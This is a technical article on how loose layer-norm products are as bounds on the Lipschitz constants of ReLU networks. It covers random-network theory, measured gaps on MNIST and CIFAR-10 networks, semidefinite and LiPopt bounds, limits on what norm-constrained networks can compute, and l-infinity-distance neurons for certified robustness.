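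The width $N$ does not appear in the result, and depth enters only through $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$, which rises from 1.30 to 1.82 when the number of hidden layers goes from 2 to 10. The same change multiplies the ℓ2 product by about $2.83^8\approx4{,}100$. An earlier paper by the same group gave an ℓ2 upper bound that still grew exponentially with depth, which left open whether some of the product's exponential growth reflected growth in the true Lipschitz constant of such networks.

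The theorem requires $N\ge C\,d\,L^6\ln(eL)$, more than three inputs, and $d\ln(eL)\ge C$. For 10 inputs and 10 hidden layers, the first condition requires a width of about 33 million even if $C=1$, which no ordinary network has. The upper bound on the true constant, which shows that the product is loose, requires only $N\ge C\,d\,L^4\ln^2(eL)$, but with $C=1$ that is still a width of about 1.1 million. For deep networks of ordinary width, the theorem suggests how the true constant behaves but does not prove it.

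The change at $p=2$ can be understood intuitively from the gradient at any fixed nonzero input, which behaves much like a list of $d$ independent standard Gaussians. Its ℓ1 norm is about $0.8d$, its ℓ2 norm about $\sqrt d$, and its largest entry only about $\sqrt{2\ln d}$. The first two match the theorem's orders for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 inputs, apart from the depth term. The largest entry is the relevant quantity for ℓ1 inputs, but its size at a single input is a misleading guide to the Lipschitz constant.

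The number of inputs far enough apart to have nearly unrelated gradients is exponential in $d$. The largest of $e^{cd}$ independent Gaussian numbers is of order $\sqrt d$, so at some input a single gradient entry becomes that large. In deeper networks, a separation of only about $1/L$ is enough, which increases the number of such inputs to about $e^{cd\ln(eL)}$ and produces the logarithm in the theorem.

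Gradients at sampled inputs therefore estimate the true constant less accurately in ℓ1 than in the other norms. With $d = 3{,}072$ input dimensions, the largest entry of a typical gradient is about 3.6, while $\sqrt d$ is about 55.

Biases can raise the true constant but cannot lower it below that of the same network without biases, because the zero-bias function is the limit of $f(tx)/t$ as $t$ grows, and $f(tx)/t$ has the same Lipschitz constant as $f$. For biases drawn from a fixed symmetric distribution with a bounded density and light tails, such as a Gaussian, Dirksen and colleagues prove a weaker upper bound in which $\sqrt L+\sqrt{\ln N}$ replaces $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$. For wide enough networks, this bound still rules out exponential growth with depth and growth like $\sqrt N$ per layer.

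### A random network with 10 inputs

This example uses $d=10$, $N=10{,}000$ and $L=2$, with weights drawn as in the theorem. The layer norms below are calculated from standard estimates for Gaussian matrices, not measured on a sampled network.

| | ℓ∞ input | ℓ2 input | ℓ1 input |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, 10,000 × 10 | 0.23 | 1.46 | 114 |
| Second layer, 10,000 × 10,000 | 116 | 2.83 | 116 |
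| Output row | 7,980 | 100 | 4.0 |
| Ordinary product | 2 × 10⁵ | 410 | 5 × 10⁴ |
| Absolute-value product | 1 × 10⁵ | – | 1 × 10⁴ |
| Chain through ℓ2 | 1,300 | 410 | 400 |
| Order of the true constant | 13 | 4 | 4 |

The expression in the width condition is about 1,080 here, so the theorem applies to this network only if its unspecified constant is below about 9. The last row also leaves out the constants $c$ and $C$. If both are near 1, the ordinary product is too large by a factor of about 100 in ℓ2, 16,000 in ℓ∞ and 13,000 in ℓ1.

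The gradient at a single point gives a rough check on the looseness. For a network with 10 inputs, a typical gradient has an ℓ1 norm of about 8 and an ℓ2 norm of about 3.1. The true Lipschitz constants for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 inputs can't be lower than these respective values, so the product bound is unlikely to be more than about 27,000 times the true constant in ℓ∞ or 130 times in ℓ2.

Most of the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 excess arises because the bounds ignore cancellation between positive and negative paths. Each input coordinate has $N^2=10^8$ paths to the output, and the absolute values of their weights add up to about 10,000. With signs included, the total has a standard deviation of only 2, so cancellation accounts for a factor of thousands. Inactive units account for a further factor of about 2. Both hidden units on a path must be on for the path to be open, so only about a quarter of the paths are open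 for any given input vector, which reduces the standard deviation to 1.

Rescaling the hidden units can lower the ordinary product to the absolute-value product but not below it, so the bound still ignores cancellation between terms of opposite sign in either norm. Rescaling halves the ℓ∞ bound, because the largest row sum in the first layer is about twice the average. It divides the ℓ1 bound by five.

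Measuring the hidden layers in ℓ2 gives a much tighter bound for all three input norms. For ℓ∞ inputs, the first factor is at most $\sqrt{10}\times1.46\approx4.6$, and multiplying it by the spectral norms of the other two layers gives a bound of about 1,300. For ℓ1 inputs, the first factor is the largest ℓ2 norm of any column of the first weight matrix, about 1.4, which gives a bound of 400. Each bound is about 100 times the order of magnitude of the corresponding true constant, as is the bound for ℓ2 inputs.

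The advantage persists with many more inputs. With 3,072 inputs and the same hidden widths, the row-sum product is about $3\times10^7$ and the chain through ℓ2 gives about $3\times10^4$, even though the norm conversion at the input now contributes a factor of $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$.

Most of the remaining factor of 100 comes from the output row. Its ℓ2 norm is 100, but a hidden-layer change is amplified by that much only if it is proportional to the output weights across all 10,000 hidden units. Within any region where the on/off pattern stays fixed, the 10 inputs can produce hidden changes in at most 10 independent directions, which are unlikely to include one close to proportional to the output weights. A typical change in the last hidden layer alters the output by about the change's own length, and the most effective change over all inputs alters it by only a few times its length.

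### Sparse and trained weights

These calculations assume that every unit takes input from all $N$ units in the previous layer and that the signs are independent. With sparse weights, the row-sum norm depends on the number of nonzero weights per row. For example, a layer of any width built from separate 4 × 4 Hadamard blocks, such as $Q$ above, has spectral norm 1 and row-sum norm 2. With blocks of size 1, all three norms are equal.

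Convolutions are sparse in this sense. A 3 × 3 convolution with 128 input channels uses 1,152 weights for each output, regardless of image size. With Gaussian weights of variance 2/1,152, a typical absolute row sum is about 38. A convolution that filters each channel separately has only nine weights per row, and with variance 2/9 the typical sum is about 3.4.

Training can also create patterns that random weights lack. In a network with six layers of 256 units, trained to reproduce a sum of sine waves, Rahaman and colleagues found that the layers' spectral norms rose as the network fitted the higher frequencies. Adding the same small amount to every weight can produce such a rise. In a Gaussian layer with $N=10{,}000$, if every weight increases by 0.00283, a fifth of the weights' standard deviation, the layer stretches a change shared equally by all the units by a factor of about 28, so the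 spectral norm rises tenfold. The typical row sum of absolute values increases by only about 2%, from 113 to 115.

The ratio of row-sum norm to spectral norm in that layer falls from about 40 to about 4. If several consecutive layers have the same shift, each layer stretches the shared change by a factor of about 28 and passes it to the next. With positive inputs, almost all the units stay on, so the true constant grows exponentially with depth and the spectral product follows it closely. The row-sum product is still too large by a factor of about 4 per layer, though this is far less than with independent signs.

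## Gaps measured on trained networks, and the cost of holding the product down

Nobody can compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a trained network of realistic size, so a measured looseness factor is usually a range. The largest gradient norm over a sample of inputs is a lower bound on the true constant. A semidefinite program gives an upper bound, usually much tighter than the layer product. Dividing the product by each bound gives the two ends of the range.

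### One hidden layer, in ℓ∞ and in ℓ2

Wang and colleagues made these measurements on fully connected ReLU networks they trained on MNIST for 10 epochs, to a test accuracy above 92%. They bounded the Lipschitz constant of a single class's score. The lower bound was the largest gradient norm at 200,000 random inputs, and the upper bound was their semidefinite relaxation of the formal constant. This relaxation has the Grothendieck guarantee for ℓ∞ and one hidden layer. For the two smallest networks, they also tried every on/off pattern of the ReLUs.

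With 16 hidden units, the ℓ∞ product was 578.5, the semidefinite bound 185.2 and the largest sampled gradient 175.2. With 256 units, they were 2,697, 425 and 307. The table gives the looseness factors at all five widths.

| Hidden units | ℓ∞ product | ℓ2 product |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 64 | 4.2 to 4.8 | 1.8 to 1.9 |
| 128 | 5.8 to 7.5 | 2.0 to 2.4 |
| 256 | 6.3 to 8.8 | 1.9 to 2.4 |

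The first two rows have single values because the sampled gradients came within 0.1% of the formal constant, and the true constant lies between the two. In these two networks, the semidefinite ℓ∞ bound was about 6% above the formal constant, although the theory allows up to 78%.

The ℓ∞ product is looser at every width, and the difference grows with width. Going from 8 to 256 units at least doubles the ℓ∞ factor but raises the ℓ2 factor by at most 45%. Wang and colleagues compare the two sets of results directly, and the widths and data match, but they don't state that they used the same trained networks for both norms. They suggest that the smaller ℓ2 gap may explain why Leino and colleagues' training method, which relies on the layer product, works for ℓ2 but not for ℓ∞.

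### Deeper networks

The same paper also gives ℓ∞ results for deeper networks with 64 units in every hidden layer. The layer counts below are the number of weight matrices, so the first row repeats the 64-unit network from the previous table.

| Layers | Product | Semidefinite bound | Largest sampled gradient | Looseness factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,208 | 288 | 254 | 4.2 to 4.8 |
| 3 | 9,024 | 529 | 312 | 17 to 29 |
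| 7 | 1.4 × 10⁷ | 5,157 | 1,169 | 2,800 to 12,000 |
| 8 | 8.2 × 10⁷ | 8,327 | 1,131 | 9,900 to 73,000 |

From two layers to eight, the product grows by an average factor of 6.4 per layer, while the largest sampled gradient grows by a factor of about 1.3 per layer. Even if the semidefinite bound were exact, the eight-layer product would be 9,900 times too large.

The range is wide for the deepest network because the semidefinite bound is 7.4 times the largest sampled gradient. Random inputs may have missed the steepest regions. The semidefinite bound may also be loose, since it has no approximation guarantee beyond one hidden layer. The formal constant it bounds may itself be well above the true constant. Wang and colleagues do not determine how much each of these contributes.

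They give no ℓ2 products for the deeper networks. The best available ℓ2 figures are for other networks and come from *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). The paper introduces LipDiff, which approximates LipSDP on networks too large for a standard solver. LipDiff replaces the matrix constraint with a penalty on the largest eigenvalue and minimises the result by gradient steps. It starts from values that reproduce the spectral product, so stopping early still gives a bound no worse than the product.

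| Network | Product ÷ semidefinite bound | Product ÷ largest sampled gradient |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer of 256 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer of 512 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 512 | 2.3 | 8.5 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 3 layers | 1.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 6 layers | 2.4 | – |

The paper reports 128 hidden units for the first network, but the network's 203,530 parameters imply 256. Its product is 9.31, compared with 35.7 for the 256-unit network of 2022. The product overstates the semidefinite bound by almost the same factor in both networks, 1.93 and 1.92, so the gap between their products mainly reflects a difference in how steep the networks are.

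The last column is harder to interpret. The sampled gradients are about a third of the semidefinite bound or less, although the test used 500,000 random inputs. Wang, Hu and colleagues doubt that this was enough, since the MNIST input cube has $2^{784}$ corners. For one hidden layer, LipSDP is at most 1.25 times the formal constant, so the first network's formal constant is at least 3.8, while its largest sampled gradient was 1.57. Either the sample missed inputs with much larger gradients, or no input produces the activation patterns with the largest gradients. The looseness factor of that network's ℓ2 product is between 1.9 and 5.9.

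In deep networks, the ℓ∞ product is much looser than the ℓ2 product, even when the high end for ℓ2 is compared with the low end for ℓ∞. With three weight matrices, the ℓ2 product is at most 8.5 times too large in the 2024 test, and the ℓ∞ product is at least 17 times too large in the 2022 test, even though the hidden layers in the 2022 test are only an eighth as wide.

For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, LipDiff cut the ℓ2 bound by 73%, or a factor of 3.7. Most of the gain came from the three dense layers at the end, where the bound fell from 67.8 to 22.4. Three consecutive convolutional layers contributed a factor of only 1.2, and the remaining layers kept their ordinary norms. The matrix for the convolutional part had 140,609 rows, too many to compute its largest eigenvalue exactly, so LipDiff used the Lanczos method, an iterative approximation. Like power iteration, Lanczos approaches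 the largest eigenvalue from below, so the AlexNet figure is an estimate rather than a certified bound.

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced LipSDP, reports that the method's tightest version almost coincided with a simple lower bound. According to Wang and colleagues, Pauli and colleagues later showed that this version is not always an upper bound. The figures above use a looser version that is valid. Syed and Hu tested newer ℓ2 bounds on MNIST networks with 100 to 400 units per layer. Their best bound was 3% to 8% below that of ECLipsE-Fast, an earlier method that also avoids semidefinite programming and needs roughly one matrix norm per layer. They report neither the spectral product nor a lower bound for these networks, so a looseness factor can't be calculated from their results.

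The tighter bounds take far more computation. For the 256-unit MNIST network of 2024, computing the product took 0.13 seconds and LipSDP took 55 seconds. For the CIFAR-10 network, LipSDP ran out of memory, and LipDiff ran for 46 minutes and used 60 gigabytes of memory.

### Multiplying an ℓ2 bound by √d

Multiplying an ℓ2 bound by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, gives a valid ℓ∞ bound. The view that this conversion is useless in practice originated with Latorre and colleagues, who developed LiPopt, a method that bounds the ℓ∞ constant directly.

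LiPopt treats the gradient norm as a polynomial whose variables, the hidden units' slopes and the input changes, all lie in fixed intervals. To prove that the polynomial is at most $\lambda$, it writes $\lambda$ minus the polynomial as a sum of terms that cannot be negative. For example, if $x$ and $y$ lie between 0 and 1, the identity

$$1-(x+y-xy)=(1-x)(1-y)\ge0$$

proves that $x+y-xy$ is at most 1. Linear programming finds the smallest $\lambda$ that has such a proof using terms up to a chosen degree. A higher degree gives a tighter bound, but the program grows quickly. For MNIST and 100 hidden units, the general version has about 1.5 million coefficients at degree 2 and 930 million at degree 3. LiPopt keeps only the terms that the network's connections require, so it works best on sparse networks.

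Latorre and colleagues first tested random networks with one or two hidden layers, averaging over ten networks for each size and sparsity. They plotted each bound's excess over the largest gradient at 50,000 sampled inputs. The row-sum product was too large to fit on any of the plots, and LipSDP multiplied by $\sqrt d$ was too large for those with one hidden layer. They report no such problem for the converted LipSDP bound with two hidden layers, which suggests that it was smaller than the row-sum product there.

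They then trained an MNIST network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and pruned 95% of its weights without losing accuracy. The largest sampled gradient was 84.2, and the best LiPopt bound was 88.3. A semidefinite relaxation gave 98.8, and the row-sum product gave 691.5, which is 7.8 to 8.2 times the true Lipschitz constant. They did not report the converted LipSDP bound because, they said, 784 inputs were too many for it to be competitive.

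We can test this claim directly with the 2022 results, because Wang and colleagues measured ℓ2 bounds at the same widths as their ℓ∞ bounds. If the networks are the same, multiplying the ℓ2 values by $\sqrt{784}=28$ gives valid ℓ∞ bounds. Every column in the table is an upper bound on the ℓ∞ constant, and "direct" means the semidefinite program for ℓ∞.

| Hidden units | Row-sum product | ℓ2 product × 28 | LiPopt, degree 2 | LipSDP × 28 | Direct |
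|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 412 | 309 | 180 | 183 | 142 |
| 16 | 579 | 390 | 259 | 246 | 185 |
| 64 | 1,208 | 630 | 510 | 352 | 288 |
| 128 | 2,004 | 867 | 780 | 426 | 346 |
| 256 | 2,697 | 1,000 | 1,012 | 521 | 425 |

When solving a semidefinite program is feasible, the one for ℓ∞ is the better choice, because converting the LipSDP bound gives a value 22% to 33% higher. This loss is modest, and at 16 or more units the converted bound is still lower than the one from degree-2 LiPopt, which was designed for ℓ∞.

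If only layer norms are practical to compute, the converted spectral product is the better choice. It is below the row-sum product at every width, by 25% with 8 units and by 63% with 256. Conversion is too loose when the alternative is a tight ℓ∞ bound, but the row-sum product is far from tight.

The conversion loses little here because the gradients are spread over many pixels. In these networks, the largest sampled gradient norm for ℓ∞ inputs is 20 to 21 times the one for ℓ2 inputs, close to the 22 expected for independent Gaussian entries and not far below the maximum of 28. The conversion loses more if a network responds mainly to a few pixels. Pruning can have this effect, so Latorre and colleagues may have been right about their own network. An input whose first-layer weights are all zero never affects the output, so part of the loss can be avoided by multiplying by the square root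 of the number of inputs that remain connected.

The conversion probably helps more for deeper networks, though this paper has no ℓ2 products to confirm it. The eight-layer network's row-sum product is $8.2\times10^7$. The converted spectral product would be smaller unless the spectral product exceeded $8.2\times10^7/28 \approx 2.9\times10^6$, which would require the eight spectral norms to have a geometric mean above 6.4. The geometric mean was 2.6 in the 2024 MNIST network, which has three weight matrices.

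Using an ℓ∞ bound for ℓ2 inputs requires no extra factor, but it is a poor choice on these networks. With 256 units, the direct ℓ∞ bound of 425 is 23 times LipSDP's ℓ2 bound of 18.6.

### Building the absolute value

So far the weights were fixed and only the bound varied. Many training methods instead hold the product down, either by adding it to the training loss or by keeping every layer's norm at 1. The bound's looseness then limits which functions the network can learn. Suppose a function has Lipschitz constant 1, but every network that computes it has a product of at least 2. If the product may not exceed 1, the network can compute at most the function scaled by 1/2, which halves its margins and certified radii.

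The absolute value is the simplest such function. Its usual form, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, has a product of $2^{1/p}\times2^{1-1/p}=2$ in every ℓp norm.

With one hidden layer, no other weights give a smaller product of layer norms. Let unit $i$ have incoming weight $w_i$ and outgoing weight $u_i$. For large positive $x$, only the units with $w_i>0$ are active, and their slopes $u_iw_i$ must add up to 1. For large negative $x$, the slopes of the units with $w_i<0$ must add up to −1. The sum of all $|u_iw_i|$ is therefore at least 2, and by Hölder's inequality the product of the two layer norms is at least as large as this sum.

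Adding layers does not help in ℓ∞, as Huster and colleagues proved. In ℓ2 it does. Consider the weights

$$W_1=\tfrac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac1{\sqrt2}&\tfrac1{\sqrt2}\\[2pt]\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad w_3=\begin{pmatrix}1.6&0.57&0.57\end{pmatrix},$$

where 0.57 stands for $0.4\sqrt2$. After the second ReLU, the first hidden unit equals $|x|/2$. The other two equal $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, each divided by $2\sqrt2$. The output is $0.8|x|+0.2|x|=|x|$. The first two matrices have spectral norm 1 and the last row has length 1.79, so the ℓ2 product is 1.79. Splitting the signed part again in further layers brings the product down towards $\sqrt3\approx1.73$.

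For a ReLU network that computes $|x|$, the product of the layers' spectral norms is at least $\sqrt2$. Biases can be ignored because their effect relative to $|x|$ vanishes for large inputs. Without biases, the inputs 1 and −1 activate separate sets of units in the first hidden layer, so the squared lengths of the two hidden vectors add up to $\|W_1\|_2^2$. The shorter vector therefore has length at most $\|W_1\|_2/\sqrt2$. The later layers must map it to an output of 1, so the product of their norms is at least $\sqrt2/\|W_1\|_2$.

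The spectral norm can be larger than the row-sum norm, as the copying layer of the previous section shows. Huster and colleagues rely on the opposite claim when they suggest that their ℓ∞ limit also applies to ℓ2. The network above shows that the limit of 2 for $|x|$ does not apply to ℓ2.

### Why a small ℓ∞ product limits bending

Huster and colleagues' theorem covers much more than the absolute value. If the input moves along a straight line, with each coordinate changing by at most 1 per unit of $t$, the network's output is a function of $t$ alone. The intrinsic variability of this function is the total amount by which its slope changes along the line, plus the absolute values of the slopes at the two far ends. A function with constant slope $s$ has variability $2|s|$. For $|t|$, the slope changes by 2 and has absolute value 1 at both ends, so the variability is 4.

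The theorem states that a ReLU network with ℓ∞ product $k$ has variability at most $2k$ along every such line. The proof follows the variability through the layers:

1. A first-layer unit is a straight line whose slope is at most its absolute row sum, so its variability is at most twice the row-sum norm of $W_1$.
2. A later unit adds up the outputs of earlier units. Its variability before the ReLU is at most its absolute row sum times the largest variability among those outputs.
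3. ReLU never increases variability. Suppose the function dips below zero, entering with slope −1 and leaving with slope 2. Its slope changes by at least 3 during the dip. ReLU replaces the dip with a flat stretch, so the slope goes from −1 to 0 and then to 2, a total change of exactly 3. If the function never comes back up, the end slope in the definition makes up the difference.

For $|t|$, the theorem gives $4\le2k$, which is why the limit is 2. The 100-unit zigzag from the previous section has a true constant of 1 but a variability of 200, so every ReLU network that computes it has an ℓ∞ product of at least 100. A sine wave over the whole line has infinite variability, so no finite bound on the product lets networks approximate it to arbitrary accuracy.

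Huster and colleagues trained MNIST networks with 500 hidden units and added the layer product to the loss as a penalty, once in ℓ∞ and once in ℓ2. A moderate penalty enlarged the region they could certify. A stronger one reduced ordinary accuracy and eventually stopped improving the certificates. Results on training images were similar, so the networks were underfitting. With more layers, the ℓ∞ penalty became hard to optimise, and the ℓ2 penalty brought only a mild improvement.

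They also penalised a semidefinite bound on the formal constant, following a method by Raghunathan and colleagues for networks with one hidden layer. This gave better certificates than the ℓ∞ product. The resulting network had a semidefinite bound of $k$ and a variability above $2k$ along one line through the input space. No network with an ℓ∞ product of $k$ could have computed that function. The tighter bound therefore enlarged the set of functions available in training, as well as giving a smaller bound after training.

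### A limit that grows with the number of inputs

The loss can be much larger than a factor of 2 when a function depends on many inputs. Zhang and colleagues study this through Boolean functions, which take inputs of 0 or 1 and return yes or no. They consider networks with affine layers and activations that act on each coordinate separately, such as ReLU.

In a network with ℓ∞ product $K$ and $d$ inputs, changing each input coordinate by 1 in turn, with the others held at their starting values, produces $d$ output changes whose sizes sum to at most $K$. For a first-layer unit, the sum is at most the unit's absolute row sum. The activation cannot enlarge any of the changes, and each later layer multiplies the largest sum among the previous layer's units by at most its own row-sum norm.

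Now let the network compute OR, which is yes if at least one input is 1. Suppose its output is at most $-m$ for no and at least $m$ for yes. Starting from all zeros, switching on any one of the $d$ inputs must raise the output by at least $2m$. Hence $2md\le K$, and the certified radius satisfies

$$\frac mK\le\frac1{2d}.$$

An unrestricted classifier could certify a radius of $\tfrac12$, because any two different Boolean inputs are a distance of 1 apart in ℓ∞. Zhang and colleagues prove that the constrained network can certify at most $1/(2d)$ with $d$ inputs, for every Boolean function whose answer changes only with the number of ones, such as AND, majority and parity. That limit is half the unrestricted radius with two inputs and $1/3072$ of it with 3,072 inputs.

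The same argument shows how loose the ℓ∞ product can be. The maximum of $d$ numbers has an ℓ∞ constant of 1, but starting from the zero vector, raising any one coordinate to 1 raises the maximum by 1. So every ReLU network that computes the maximum has a row-sum product of at least $d$, whatever its weights or depth.

The limit applies to the smallest radius over all $2^d$ Boolean inputs. It shows that a network with small row sums is bad at taking maxima and minima, which many ℓ∞-Lipschitz functions need. It does not imply that an image classifier must have a radius of $1/(2d)$ on photographs, since photographs occupy a tiny part of the input space and their labels may not depend on single pixels.

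### Units that compute maxima directly

One remedy is to replace ReLU with GroupSort, which can return the larger of two numbers in one sorting layer. The switching argument still limits GroupSort, though less severely. Sorting pairs can at most double the total of the changes, so a network with a product of 1 needs at least $\log_2d$ sorting layers to compute the maximum of $d$ numbers. Repeatedly keeping the larger number from each pair achieves this, and takes 12 layers for 3,072 inputs.

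Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons*, replace the whole unit. An ℓ∞-distance neuron has a stored vector $w$ and a bias $b$, and computes

$$u(x)=\|x-w\|_\infty+b.$$

By the triangle inequality, $u$ changes by at most the ℓ∞ distance $x$ moves. The neuron is therefore 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ for any weights, and so is every network built from such neurons. There are no row sums to compute or constrain, and the certified radius is half the margin.

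One neuron with $w=0$ and $b=0$ computes $|x|$ for a single input and the maximum for any number of nonnegative inputs. With $b=-\tfrac12$ it computes OR with the best possible radius of $\tfrac12$.

Two layers are enough to certify a training set as well as any classifier could. In the construction, each first-layer neuron stores one training example and outputs the input's distance to it. Each class has a second-layer neuron that stores a large number $C$ in the positions of that class's examples and zeros elsewhere. On a bounded set of inputs, this neuron outputs $C$ minus the distance to the nearest example of its class. The margin at a training example is therefore the distance to the nearest example of another class, and the certified radius is half that distance. No classifier can certify a larger radius for both examples in the closest pair from different classes, because their certified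 balls would overlap.

Huster and colleagues used a similar construction, based on distances to the nearest examples, to show how much robustness a small Lipschitz constant permits in principle. For 95% of MNIST images, the nearest image of another class is at least 0.98 away in ℓ∞ and 4.06 in ℓ2. For CIFAR-10 the distances are 0.392 and 4.58. Some Lipschitz function can certify 95% of each dataset at half these distances, which is about 50/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10. They caution that this function would probably generalise poorly to new images.

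Such networks are hard to train because the output of an ℓ∞-distance neuron normally depends only on the coordinate furthest from its stored value. The gradient is zero for all the others, so most weights receive no update. Zhang, Cai and colleagues start with an ℓp distance for a moderate $p$, which depends on every coordinate, and raise $p$ during training until the neuron behaves like the ℓ∞ version.

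In the follow-up by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, each unit sorts the absolute differences $|x_i-w_i|$ and takes a weighted sum, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Putting all the weight on the largest difference gives the ℓ∞-distance neuron.

### Certified accuracies

Certified robust accuracy shows what these designs achieve on test images. The figures below are published results from 2021 and 2022, not current records.

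| Network | Dataset | Norm and radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-distance network, 2021 | MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 93% |
| ℓ∞-distance network, 2021 | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 35% |
| Sorted distances, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 40% |
| Leino and colleagues, 2021 | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 58% |

The last row shows a ReLU-type network trained with the spectral product. Its higher percentage does not mean it is more robust than the two CIFAR-10 networks above it, because neither ball contains the other. On MNIST, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 includes changes of ℓ2 length up to 8.4. The 95.7% that Tobler and colleagues certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3 is therefore a much weaker guarantee than the 93% in the first row.
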